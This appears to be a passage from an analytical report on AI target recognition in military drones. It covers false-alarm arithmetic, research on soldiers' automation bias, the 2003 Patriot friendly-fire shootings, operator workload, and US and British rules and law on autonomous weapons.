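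None of these accounts gives an error rate, and a search found no measurements of field accuracy from 2025 or 2026. The Army may well have figures but keep them secret, since they would show an enemy when the software fails. Earlier comparisons between analysts and Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began applying AI to drone video in 2017, are no substitute because the models have changed so much since. A commander should therefore ask for two numbers from Yuma: the share of real targets the software finds, and the number of false alarms it raises over ground with no enemy.

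### Why most alarms can be wrong

False alarms over empty ground matter because most ground is empty. *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for finding camouflaged objects on images that contained none. One method raised a false alarm in 97.4 per cent of cases on average, and another in 49.3 per cent. Developers had built and tested such methods on the assumption that every image had something hidden in it. The images showed general scenes, not battlefields, but a drone flying over a quiet forest also collects images with nothing hidden in them.

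Even with a much better detector, most of the objects it flags as enemy vehicles can be something else. Suppose a drone passes over 10,000 objects, of which 50 are enemy vehicles. The detector finds 95 per cent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. It therefore flags about 48 enemy vehicles and 199 other objects, so about 80 per cent of its flags are wrong.

- It flags about 47 of the 50 enemy vehicles.
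- It also flags 199 of the other 9,950 objects.

Only about one in five alarms is correct (47 of about 246). The detector still classifies 98 per cent of the objects correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.5 per cent.

If *p* is the share of objects that are enemy vehicles, *d* the share of those that the detector finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

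share of alarms that are right = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 199 | 19 per cent |
| Detector finds 99 per cent of enemy vehicles | 49.5 | 199 | 20 per cent |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of other objects | 47.5 | 19.9 | 70 per cent |
| 500 enemy vehicles | 475 | 190 | 71 per cent |
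| 5 enemy vehicles | 4.75 | 199.9 | 2 per cent |

Reducing false flags makes alarms much more trustworthy, while finding more of the enemy barely helps. The last two rows also show that nobody can tell from the software alone how far to trust an alarm. The same alarm deserves trust on the morning of an enemy attack but very little on a quiet flank a week earlier.

### Turning 25,000 reports into a picture

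Bell's intelligence staff received 25,000 spot reports from drones in ten days and used a language model to help sort and summarise them. Unlike recognition software, which labels images, the model worked on reports that a person or machine had already written.

Summarizing reports doesn't correct wrong labels. If only one report in five had been right, as in the example, headquarters would have received 20,000 wrong ones. The actual share of correct reports was probably much higher, since soldiers watching the video would have discarded many errors, but Bell gave no figure. Repetition is a subtler danger because three drones that pass the same tractor may each report a tank, and a program that counts reports would treat the mistake as confirmed three times. Developers can reduce this problem by matching reports by place and time. An exercise is a good place to test the matching because the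 trainers know where every enemy vehicle was.

Army aviators want drones to send pilots fewer reports. Major General Cain Baker, who commands the Army's aviation centre, complains in Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors* that pilots already have too many screens and data feeds. He wants teams of drones that, like scout helicopter crews in the past, share what they sense and steer round threats without calling the cockpit about every spot report. Drones would need a rule for choosing which reports to send, whereas those crews knew which ones pilots needed. Pilots would never check the reports that the rule left out.

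### Soldiers make mistakes too

A fair comparison between the software and a soldier has to count the soldier's errors too. People are poor at long, dull searches. In MilitarySpot's *army soldiers test new sensor capabilities*, a researcher who tests Army sensors explains that performance breaks down when people concentrate on one task for a long time, so the researchers limit how many images they show each soldier. That is good experimental practice, but it means that the test measures a fairly fresh soldier, while a soldier on a real screen may have been awake since the day before.

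No human error rates from the field were found either, so the next example uses invented ones. Suppose a soldier recognises 90 per cent of enemy vehicles and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of everything else. If he examined all 10,000 objects, he would correctly report 45 enemy vehicles and mistake 995 other objects for them. At 15 seconds an object, this would take him almost 42 hours. If he checked only the detector's 246 alarms, he would need about an hour. He would correctly report about 43 enemy vehicles and mistake about 20 other objects for them, so 68 per cent of his reports would be right.

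By these figures, the soldier and the software do far better together than either does alone, though they miss a few more vehicles. The calculation assumes that they make different mistakes. But they may make the same ones, since both work from the same blurred picture and people sometimes accept a wrong label simply because a machine supplied it.

Decoys are designed to fool both the detector and the soldier who checks its results. The detector should label an inflatable tank with the right shape as a "tank", which in a sense is what it was built to do. Suppose the enemy adds 50 decoys, the detector flags 95 per cent of them and the soldier accepts half of those. About 24 decoys get through, and the share of his reports that are right drops from 68 to 49 per cent. More pictures from the same camera won't help him much, but a cold engine or a complete lack of tracks in the mud might reveal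 a decoy.

The opposite trick is to hide a real vehicle. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tests printed patches on the hulls of uncrewed boats. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could hide the boat from one detector in 6 of 33 images and from another in 8 of 35. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. The patches never caused a detector to classify the boat as a fishing vessel. A hidden boat would also still show on radar, so a check that compares the two sensors would flag a radar track with no matching object on camera. The samples are small and the targets are at sea, but the same check could help a screen on land.

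### What a mistake costs

In a screen, a false alarm wastes the time spent checking it. If a drone takes two minutes to check each of the 199 false alarms, they use up about six and a half hours of flying, which is tolerable. Missing the enemy is the more serious mistake. Even so, a mediocre detector can give good warning, because enemy vehicles tend to travel together. If a detector found only 40 per cent of vehicles and missed each one independently, it would still raise at least one alarm for a column of eight about 98 per cent of the time. The chance would be lower in fog or against good camouflage, which would hide all eight at once.

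In an attack, the reverse is true, and a false alarm is worse than a miss. A missed tank is usually left for someone else to hit later, while a false alarm may kill a family in a van or the crew of a friendly vehicle. If armed drones struck everything the detector flagged, 199 strikes would be on things that were not enemy vehicles. Many would hit rocks or empty sheds, but if one in ten hit an occupied civilian or friendly vehicle, that would be about 20 strikes.

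The same alarm should be treated differently in a screen and in an attack. If *F* is the harm from acting on a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a miss, it is worth acting when the chance that the alarm is right exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a miss in a screen is 50 times as bad as a wasted look, a drone should check any alarm with more than a 2 per cent chance of being right. If hitting the wrong vehicle in an attack is 50 times as bad as letting a real target go, nobody should fire when that chance is below 98 per cent. These weights are invented, and an attacker also has a legal duty to verify the target, whatever the weights.

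The detector's alarms are right 19 per cent of the time, which is easily enough to justify sending a drone but far too low to justify firing a gun. A soldier's check raises that to 68 per cent, still well below what firing requires. To raise it far enough, the soldier probably needs information that isn't in the picture, which he could get, for instance, by calling the neighbouring battalion to ask whether it has any vehicles on that road.

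## Human judgement when contact is made

The estimate that 68 per cent of a soldier's reports would be right assumed that he spent 15 seconds on each detector alarm and judged it for himself. After contact, he may have less time and may not have slept for two days, and the machine's label appears on the screen before he has looked at the vehicle.

Soldiers can misjudge a machine's output in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it deserves trust.

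### What a weak check is worth

The detector in the earlier example raised about 47 correct alarms and 199 false ones. Suppose the reviewer approves 95 per cent of the correct alarms but rejects only half of the false ones. He approves about 45 enemy vehicles and 100 other objects, so only 31 per cent of his approved targets are correct. The next table compares him with other reviewers, using invented rates.

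| Reviewer | Correct alarms approved | False alarms approved | Share of approved targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.5 | 199 | 19 per cent |
| Weak: approves 95 per cent of correct alarms and 50 per cent of false ones | 45.1 | 99.5 | 31 per cent |
| Careful: 90 and 10 per cent | 42.8 | 19.9 | 68 per cent |
| Suspicious: 50 and 5 per cent | 23.8 | 10 | 70 per cent |
| Nearly perfect: 95 and 0.5 per cent | 45.1 | 1 | 98 per cent |

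A commander who counted only the enemy vehicles destroyed would prefer the weak reviewer to the careful one. The suspicious reviewer approves few false alarms but rejects half of the real targets. This might be acceptable in an attack, but on a screen it would leave the brigade without warning. Only the last reviewer reaches the 98 per cent that the earlier example required before anyone fired, and he lets through one false alarm in 199.

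### Judging aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. Parts of each picture were hidden, and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the survey described it as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

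People changed 23 per cent of their answers after advice. When the adviser was an AI, those who knew least about AI changed about 20 per cent, those with a moderate background changed 25 per cent, and those with the most changed 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But the differences are modest, and the 16 per cent figure probably comes from few people, since only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

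Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. In practice, the respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser. The survey is therefore better evidence of how readily people rely on a machine than of how often they do so unwisely.

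Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the first survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were better from the start, with 77 per cent correct during practice against 52 per cent for the comparison group.

For the easier aircraft, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

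This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The two surveys were three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey for very little course credit, which is very different from making decisions in a firefight.

The 8.3 per cent also leaves out cadets who were wrong before the AI agreed with them. If they misjudged 23 per cent of aircraft, as in practice, and switched to a wrong answer in another 8.3 per cent, they would accept about 31 per cent of the machine's errors. If a reviewer accepted the same share of the detector's false alarms and 95 per cent of its correct detections, about 42 per cent of the targets he approved would be correct. This is only a rough comparison, because the cadets judged aircraft silhouettes rather than drone video.

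### Advice about killing

People relied on a machine much more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

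| Result when the robot disagreed | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification | 58.3 per cent | 67.3 per cent |
| Accuracy before and after the robot's advice | 72.1 to 53.8 per cent | 65.0 to 41.3 per cent |
| Reversed their decision about killing | 61.9 per cent | 66.7 per cent |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online version, people changed their identification 67.9 per cent of the time with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box, which looks much more like a military display.

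Participants could think for as long as they liked once the picture returned, so time pressure can't explain these results. The picture contained nothing they could check, so they had only a brief memory to rely on, and those who gave way had been less sure of it from the start. The cadets could compare a wing with a guide, which is probably one reason they gave way less often. The two rates are not directly comparable, though, because Holbrook's rate counts only trials in which the machine disagreed.

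A drone operator with a steady view of a parked vehicle is in a similar position to the cadets, while one who glimpses a shape through smoke is closer to Holbrook's participants. Contact makes such glimpses more common. But Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and wasn't particularly stressful.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with their adviser for longer, in a three-month command-and-control simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets (about 48 per cent) changed their answer, whether the adviser was a robot or a person. When the adviser then recommended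 protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

No group answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked twice. A moral dilemma is also very different from identifying a tank. The result matters more for a commander, who may be swayed by the last recommendation he hears.

| Study | Participants | Time for the first judgement | Main difference from contact |
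|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | 7 or 10 seconds | Untrained people in no danger |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | 7 or 10 seconds | No danger, and a single type of task |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians in two experiments | As long as they liked | A memory test with nothing to check |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | No limit reported | A moral choice, with no target to identify |

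There seems to be no published experiment in which exhausted soldiers, or soldiers under fire, review a machine's targets. Colonel Bell of the 101st Airborne Division wants drones simple enough for a 19-year-old private who has been awake for 48 hours, so it is most important to test the judgement of soldiers that tired.

### Turning down good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, far more often than they followed wrong advice. If so, training that protects officers from automation bias may do nothing to reduce algorithm aversion.

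The figures probably exaggerate the problem. Each of the 236 cadets judged five easier aircraft, and four of the nine versions of the test gave AI advice, so there were about 524 trials with advice. The published total is 516, so it appears to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The advice should have been correct in about half, or 258, yet Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections of correct advice. In many of these cases, the cadet may already have been right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

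The error also occurred in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead uses the case to show how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to accidents. Both explanations could be true, since a crew may reject a correct answer partly because the system presents it badly.

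A soldier's experience with a machine can lead him to trust it too little or too much. When four alarms in five are false, he will probably start to dismiss them. But in research reviewed by Lyell and Coiera, and cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Improving the detector may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

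### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, U.S. Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. These are the closest real examples of the problem, because in both cases people had to judge what the system was tracking.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), explains how the battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, although the crew only had to worry about those Iraq might have. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them.

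The battery's crew saw a symbol on their display for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, which the aircrew didn't know about.

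The Patriot crew also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, published by the Australian Army, gives a figure of three minutes between the wrong classification and the aircraft's destruction, but this may include the missile's flight time.

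The crew believed they were firing in self-defence. The inquiry found that the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The American investigation blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. Following every instruction therefore does not ensure that a person will reject a machine's mistaken proposal, and in this case two allies were killed.

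In April 2003 a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. If all three groups relied on similar radar data, their agreement was little extra evidence that the identification was correct.

A third Patriot battery wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets hit is 18 per cent. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same share for friendly aircraft among Patriot engagements and called it unacceptable. By comparison, the weak reviewer in the first table is wrong about 69 per cent of the targets he approves.

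Later reviews disagreed about what most needed fixing:

- A Defense Science Board task force concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also criticised poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors.
- An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft.
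- Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* identified the main human failing as a loss of effective control, meaning that the operators were no longer the ones really deciding whether to shoot.
- Ding attributes part of the problem to the way the military bought and developed the software.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but they would still have had a missile symbol, no friendly reply and a minute to decide. The crew could not have made a well-informed choice unless someone had first loaded the codes and restored communications.

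### How many machines one person can manage

A Patriot crew ran one battery, but armies want each drone operator to manage several aircraft. Researchers who study human control of robots use "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can manage at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it.

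Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1, rounded down.

If a drone can fly for 120 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it, the operator can look after four others before returning to the first, so he can manage five in total. The next table shows how this number changes with different times, which are also invented.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Machines per operator |
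|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet search | 120 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 |
| Drone needs less help | 270 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 |
| Operator works faster | 120 seconds | 15 seconds | 9 |
| Contact | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 1 |

In contact, the drone needs attention again after 15 seconds because the scene changes as vehicles move and people run. The formula gives 1.5, so the operator can manage only one drone.

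A single contact is enough to overload an operator who has five drones. Each quiet drone needs his attention for 30 seconds in every 150, or 20 per cent of his time, so five keep him fully occupied. A drone in contact needs 30 seconds in every 45, or 67 per cent. With four quiet drones as well, he would need 147 per cent of his time. He could keep up with one drone in contact and one quiet drone, but a second quiet drone would overload him.

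If all five drones find something at once, the last has to wait two minutes, and a column moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels a kilometre in that time. A reconnaissance drone can keep watching while it waits, but a weapon with a 30-second veto, like the one described earlier, would already have acted.

One operator controlled five drones in the 101st's Montana trial. That number matches the formula's result only by coincidence, because the times in the example are invented. In Wright's transcript, Bell doesn't say how often each drone needed attention or whether the operator had to identify targets at the same time. The trial is therefore evidence that one person can direct five aircraft, but it provides little evidence about whether that person can judge five possible targets.

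The division's guidance system for attack drones flies the final approach for the operator, so it should reduce interaction time without reducing the time he spends looking at the target. A display that lets him approve targets with one tap could also reduce interaction time, but perhaps by encouraging him to look less carefully. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a similar danger for a fighter pilot supervising several drones, who might overlook a civilian aircraft on a list of targets when rushed. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it seems reasonable given the fan-out calculation.

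### Less than a minute to fire

Bell's battalions sometimes fired a mortar less than a minute after identifying a target. That leaves little time to discover a mistake, for example through a call from a neighbouring battalion saying that the target is its truck.

The Patriot crew had a similar amount of time but believed a missile was about to hit them. A mortar crew often has no such emergency. A column moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in a minute, so a delayed round will probably miss unless someone updates the target's position. A machine gun in a bunker will usually still be there a minute later. A commander could therefore demand speed against moving armour and require a second check before anyone fires at a stationary target that threatens nobody.

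Software can also increase the number of decisions each person has to make. Kahn and colleagues cite a case in which 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If the number of targets was similar, each person handled about 100 times as many. Fewer people were left to notice when something was wrong, although each did not necessarily have a hundredth of the time to judge, because the software did much of the work that the others had once done.

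### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training is the most obvious remedy, and the West Point results give it some support. But its content matters, since training the Patriot crew to trust the system was part of the problem. Soldiers need practice with false alarms, including convincing ones, and instructors could insert wrong labels into exercises to see who catches them. Progress may be slow, since ten years after the shootings DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still considered Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also warns that the way an interface works can lead even highly trained pilots into automation bias.

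Another option is to show operators how reliable the machine is. Jules Hurst argues in Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025) that operators need to know its approximate accuracy in different situations. The cadets responded to such information, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The matched civilians barely distinguished between the two.

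However, the "thoroughly tested" adviser was no more accurate, because right and wrong advice was assigned at random, so the cadets were responding to a description that had no bearing on accuracy. A confidence score on a drone's display could mislead soldiers in the same way if nobody has checked it in the current weather and terrain.

A second sensor gives the reviewer new evidence. If it confirms 90 per cent of the enemy vehicles that the weak reviewer approved, but only 5 per cent of the false targets, the share of approved targets that are real rises from 31 to 89 per cent, though four or five real ones are missed. This assumes that the two sensors make different mistakes. The benefit also depends on what soldiers conclude when the second sensor detects nothing. The Patriot crew had a second source in the friend-or-foe system, but they and the software treated the lack of a response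 as a sign of an enemy.

Slower approval works best if new information arrives during the delay. A few more seconds might have saved the Tornado because its flight path was changing. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time but no new information, and they still deferred to the robot. They had also recorded their own judgement before hearing from it, so asking soldiers to answer first may not be enough. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Their study didn't test these methods, and the evidence they cite for them comes from an experiment on planning healthy meals.

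Delays add up when there are many alarms. Checking all 246 of the detector's alarms would take about an hour at 15 seconds each, but about four hours at a minute each. It makes more sense to check quickly whether an alarm needs another look and save the slow check for the few targets that someone wants to attack.

Giving each operator fewer drones would leave more time for these checks, but assigning one operator to every drone would require many more operators. A compromise is to have one person manage five drones while nothing is happening and a second take over the four quiet ones as soon as the fifth makes contact. If each quiet drone took 20 per cent of the second operator's time, the four would take 80 per cent, and he too would be overloaded if one of them found the enemy. Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing this arrangement with one operator for all five, although the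 101st already has the equipment for such a trial.

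## Delegating the decision to use force

When one operator can't keep up with five drones, an army can give him fewer drones or let the drones attack without waiting for his approval. The second choice is a big step even if the aircraft barely changes. If a scouting drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, someone can still correct its report, but an armed drone that attacks based on the same mistake may kill the driver.

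### Four ways to share an attack

| Arrangement | Who picks the target | If the person does nothing | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | A person; the machine finishes the strike | No attack | An attack on a target already chosen goes ahead |
| Approval | The machine proposes; a person accepts or refuses | No attack | No new attack |
| Veto | The machine; a person can stop it | Attack | Attack, unless designers make the weapon hold fire |
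| Full delegation | The machine, within limits that people set beforehand | Attack | Attack |

If a weapon fires after a countdown unless its operator vetoes the attack, jamming the link leaves the decision entirely to the weapon, because the operator can no longer stop it. Designers can prevent this by making the weapon hold fire whenever it loses its operator's signal. The enemy can then stop it from firing by jamming the link, so an army has to choose between that risk and the risk of an attack nobody can veto.

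Whether an operator must approve each strike or can only veto it often depends more on orders and settings than on the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius drones, which can find and track targets and coordinate their attacks. Their maker, Anduril, has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call. A new instruction could change the operator's role from approval to veto overnight, and an inspector could not tell by looking at the aircraft.

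### A drone that has lost its operator

Terminal guidance keeps a drone on its chosen target after the link is lost. In Wright's transcript, Colonel Bell explains that the operator selects "the person or the target", the drone locks on, and then flies itself to impact. Without the link, the drone can't be called back, and neither can a mortar bomb, but the drone is more autonomous because it follows an object instead of falling on a fixed place. If the chosen truck passes behind a barn and a different truck drives out, the software may follow the second truck, which nobody chose.

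The time since a person last looked matters too. The next table assumes that the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and the target can drive at 30.

| Distance left when the link fails | Time to impact | How far the target can drive |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 7 seconds | 60 metres |
| 500 metres | 18 seconds | 150 metres |
| 2 kilometres | 72 seconds | 600 metres |
| 10 kilometres | 6 minutes | 3 kilometres |

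If the software takes over 200 metres from the target, the drone is completing an attack the operator began, but at 10 kilometres it is looking for a vehicle that somebody saw six minutes ago. The difference is clearest when the software loses sight of the target. If the drone then abandons the attack and crashes in an empty field, only the operator has chosen a target. If it searches for the same truck, the software has to identify which truck the operator chose, and if it attacks any truck nearby, it has selected its own target.

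Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation it detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within a 10-kilometre radius, an area of 314 square kilometres, about the size of Malta. The order to attack that formation has then become close to an order to attack any tank in the area.

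### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one that operators can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

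Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon with terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chose its target. So does a system that finds, identifies and prioritises possible targets, as long as a person selects which to attack. That person may select a specific target group, such as one particular tank formation, but not every tank of a certain model. The directive doesn't settle whether a formation still counts as a specific target group after it scatters, and Just Security calls for the Pentagon to clarify this.

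The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 edition never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 edition doesn't use it either. Instead, designers must build weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and in 2016 American diplomats told the UN that the right level depends on the circumstances. With a gun that shoots down missiles, an officer may exercise that judgment when switching it on. This flexibility is useful, but the phrase alone rules out very little.

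The review process has more force. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check that:

- the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks an operator
- its design takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets
- testing covers realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts
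- lawyers have reviewed it.

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially, or if the enemy's likely countermeasures do. The rule is sensible because recognition software can perform badly in unfamiliar surroundings.

Senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed or uncrewed vehicles, or weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force. But the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A ground robot may defend itself against drones without senior review if an operator supervises it, but a robot that selects people to shoot needs both reviews.

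The process has exceptions. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted fewer waivers and more openness about the reviews, and objected that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) were more positive, saying the new edition made a vague procedure usable without adding major limits.

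The 2023 edition also dropped the 2012 rule against semi-autonomous weapons choosing new targets after losing their link. The definitions still have much the same effect, because a weapon that chooses a new target is no longer semi-autonomous. But no equivalent restriction automatically stops an approved autonomous weapon from selecting targets when its link fails.

The directive may soon be replaced. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, but no revised text had appeared publicly by late November. A Bloomberg report, republished as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine approved in April. The doctrine predicts that AI will start actions while people monitor them, and acknowledges that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".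 It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts could be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes possible future practice.

The definitions also matter outside the Pentagon. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute, partly over the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. A company that refuses such use still has to decide whether its model may propose targets for a person to approve.

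### British policy

Britain's rules for military AI are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024. It covers everything from paperwork to weapons and puts into practice five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. The main rule for weapons, also from 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any that identify, select and attack targets. This phrase is about as flexible as the American one, and it doesn't specify whether a person must approve an attack or only be able to veto it.

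The scope of Britain's earlier policy on autonomous weapons depended on how it defined "autonomous". As Lundgren and Wood point out, British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word for systems that could understand higher-level intent, and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A drone that chose and attacked tanks alone, without understanding why, would not have counted as autonomous. The 2022 doctrine softened the definition and limited the promise to armed autonomous aircraft.

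### The law of targeting and surrender

The main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China are parties. The United States is not, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. Four duties matter most here:

- Distinction: attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives.
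- Precaution: do everything feasible to verify the target, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful.
- Doubt: treat a person as a civilian if it is doubtful whether he is one.
- Surrender: do not attack anyone who clearly shows that he intends to surrender, provided that he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape.

These duties bind the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, so a commander can break the law by using a weapon in the wrong place even if it works as designed. A gun that fires at every fast object coming towards it may be lawful on a warship in open water and unlawful beside an airport.

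The duty to call off an attack is hard to apply to terminal guidance, because nobody can stop the drone after the link fails. The law requires only what is feasible, and nobody can call back a shell either, so this doesn't make the drone unlawful. But a commander who releases the drone 10 kilometres from the target, when he could have waited until it was 500 metres away, gives up nearly six minutes in which he might have noticed a mistake.

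The protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the rule. When Britain ratified it, the government declared that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The second point is weaker for an uncrewed picket, where there may be no troops to protect. In 2023, the Pentagon added its own presumption to its law-of-war manual, requiring commanders to treat people as protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

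Surrender raises a newer problem. The protocol protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as surrendering. A rifleman 50 metres away should recognise raised hands, but it is less clear what an attacker should recognise when a camera records the hands and nobody is watching. It makes more sense to hold the army to what its sensors could have shown than only to what a person saw, because otherwise it could reduce its duties by looking less.

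### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. By 2026 its expert group had agreed to describe lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by their operator. Lundgren and Wood object that this description could include a weapon built only to destroy equipment, if the falling debris can kill someone.

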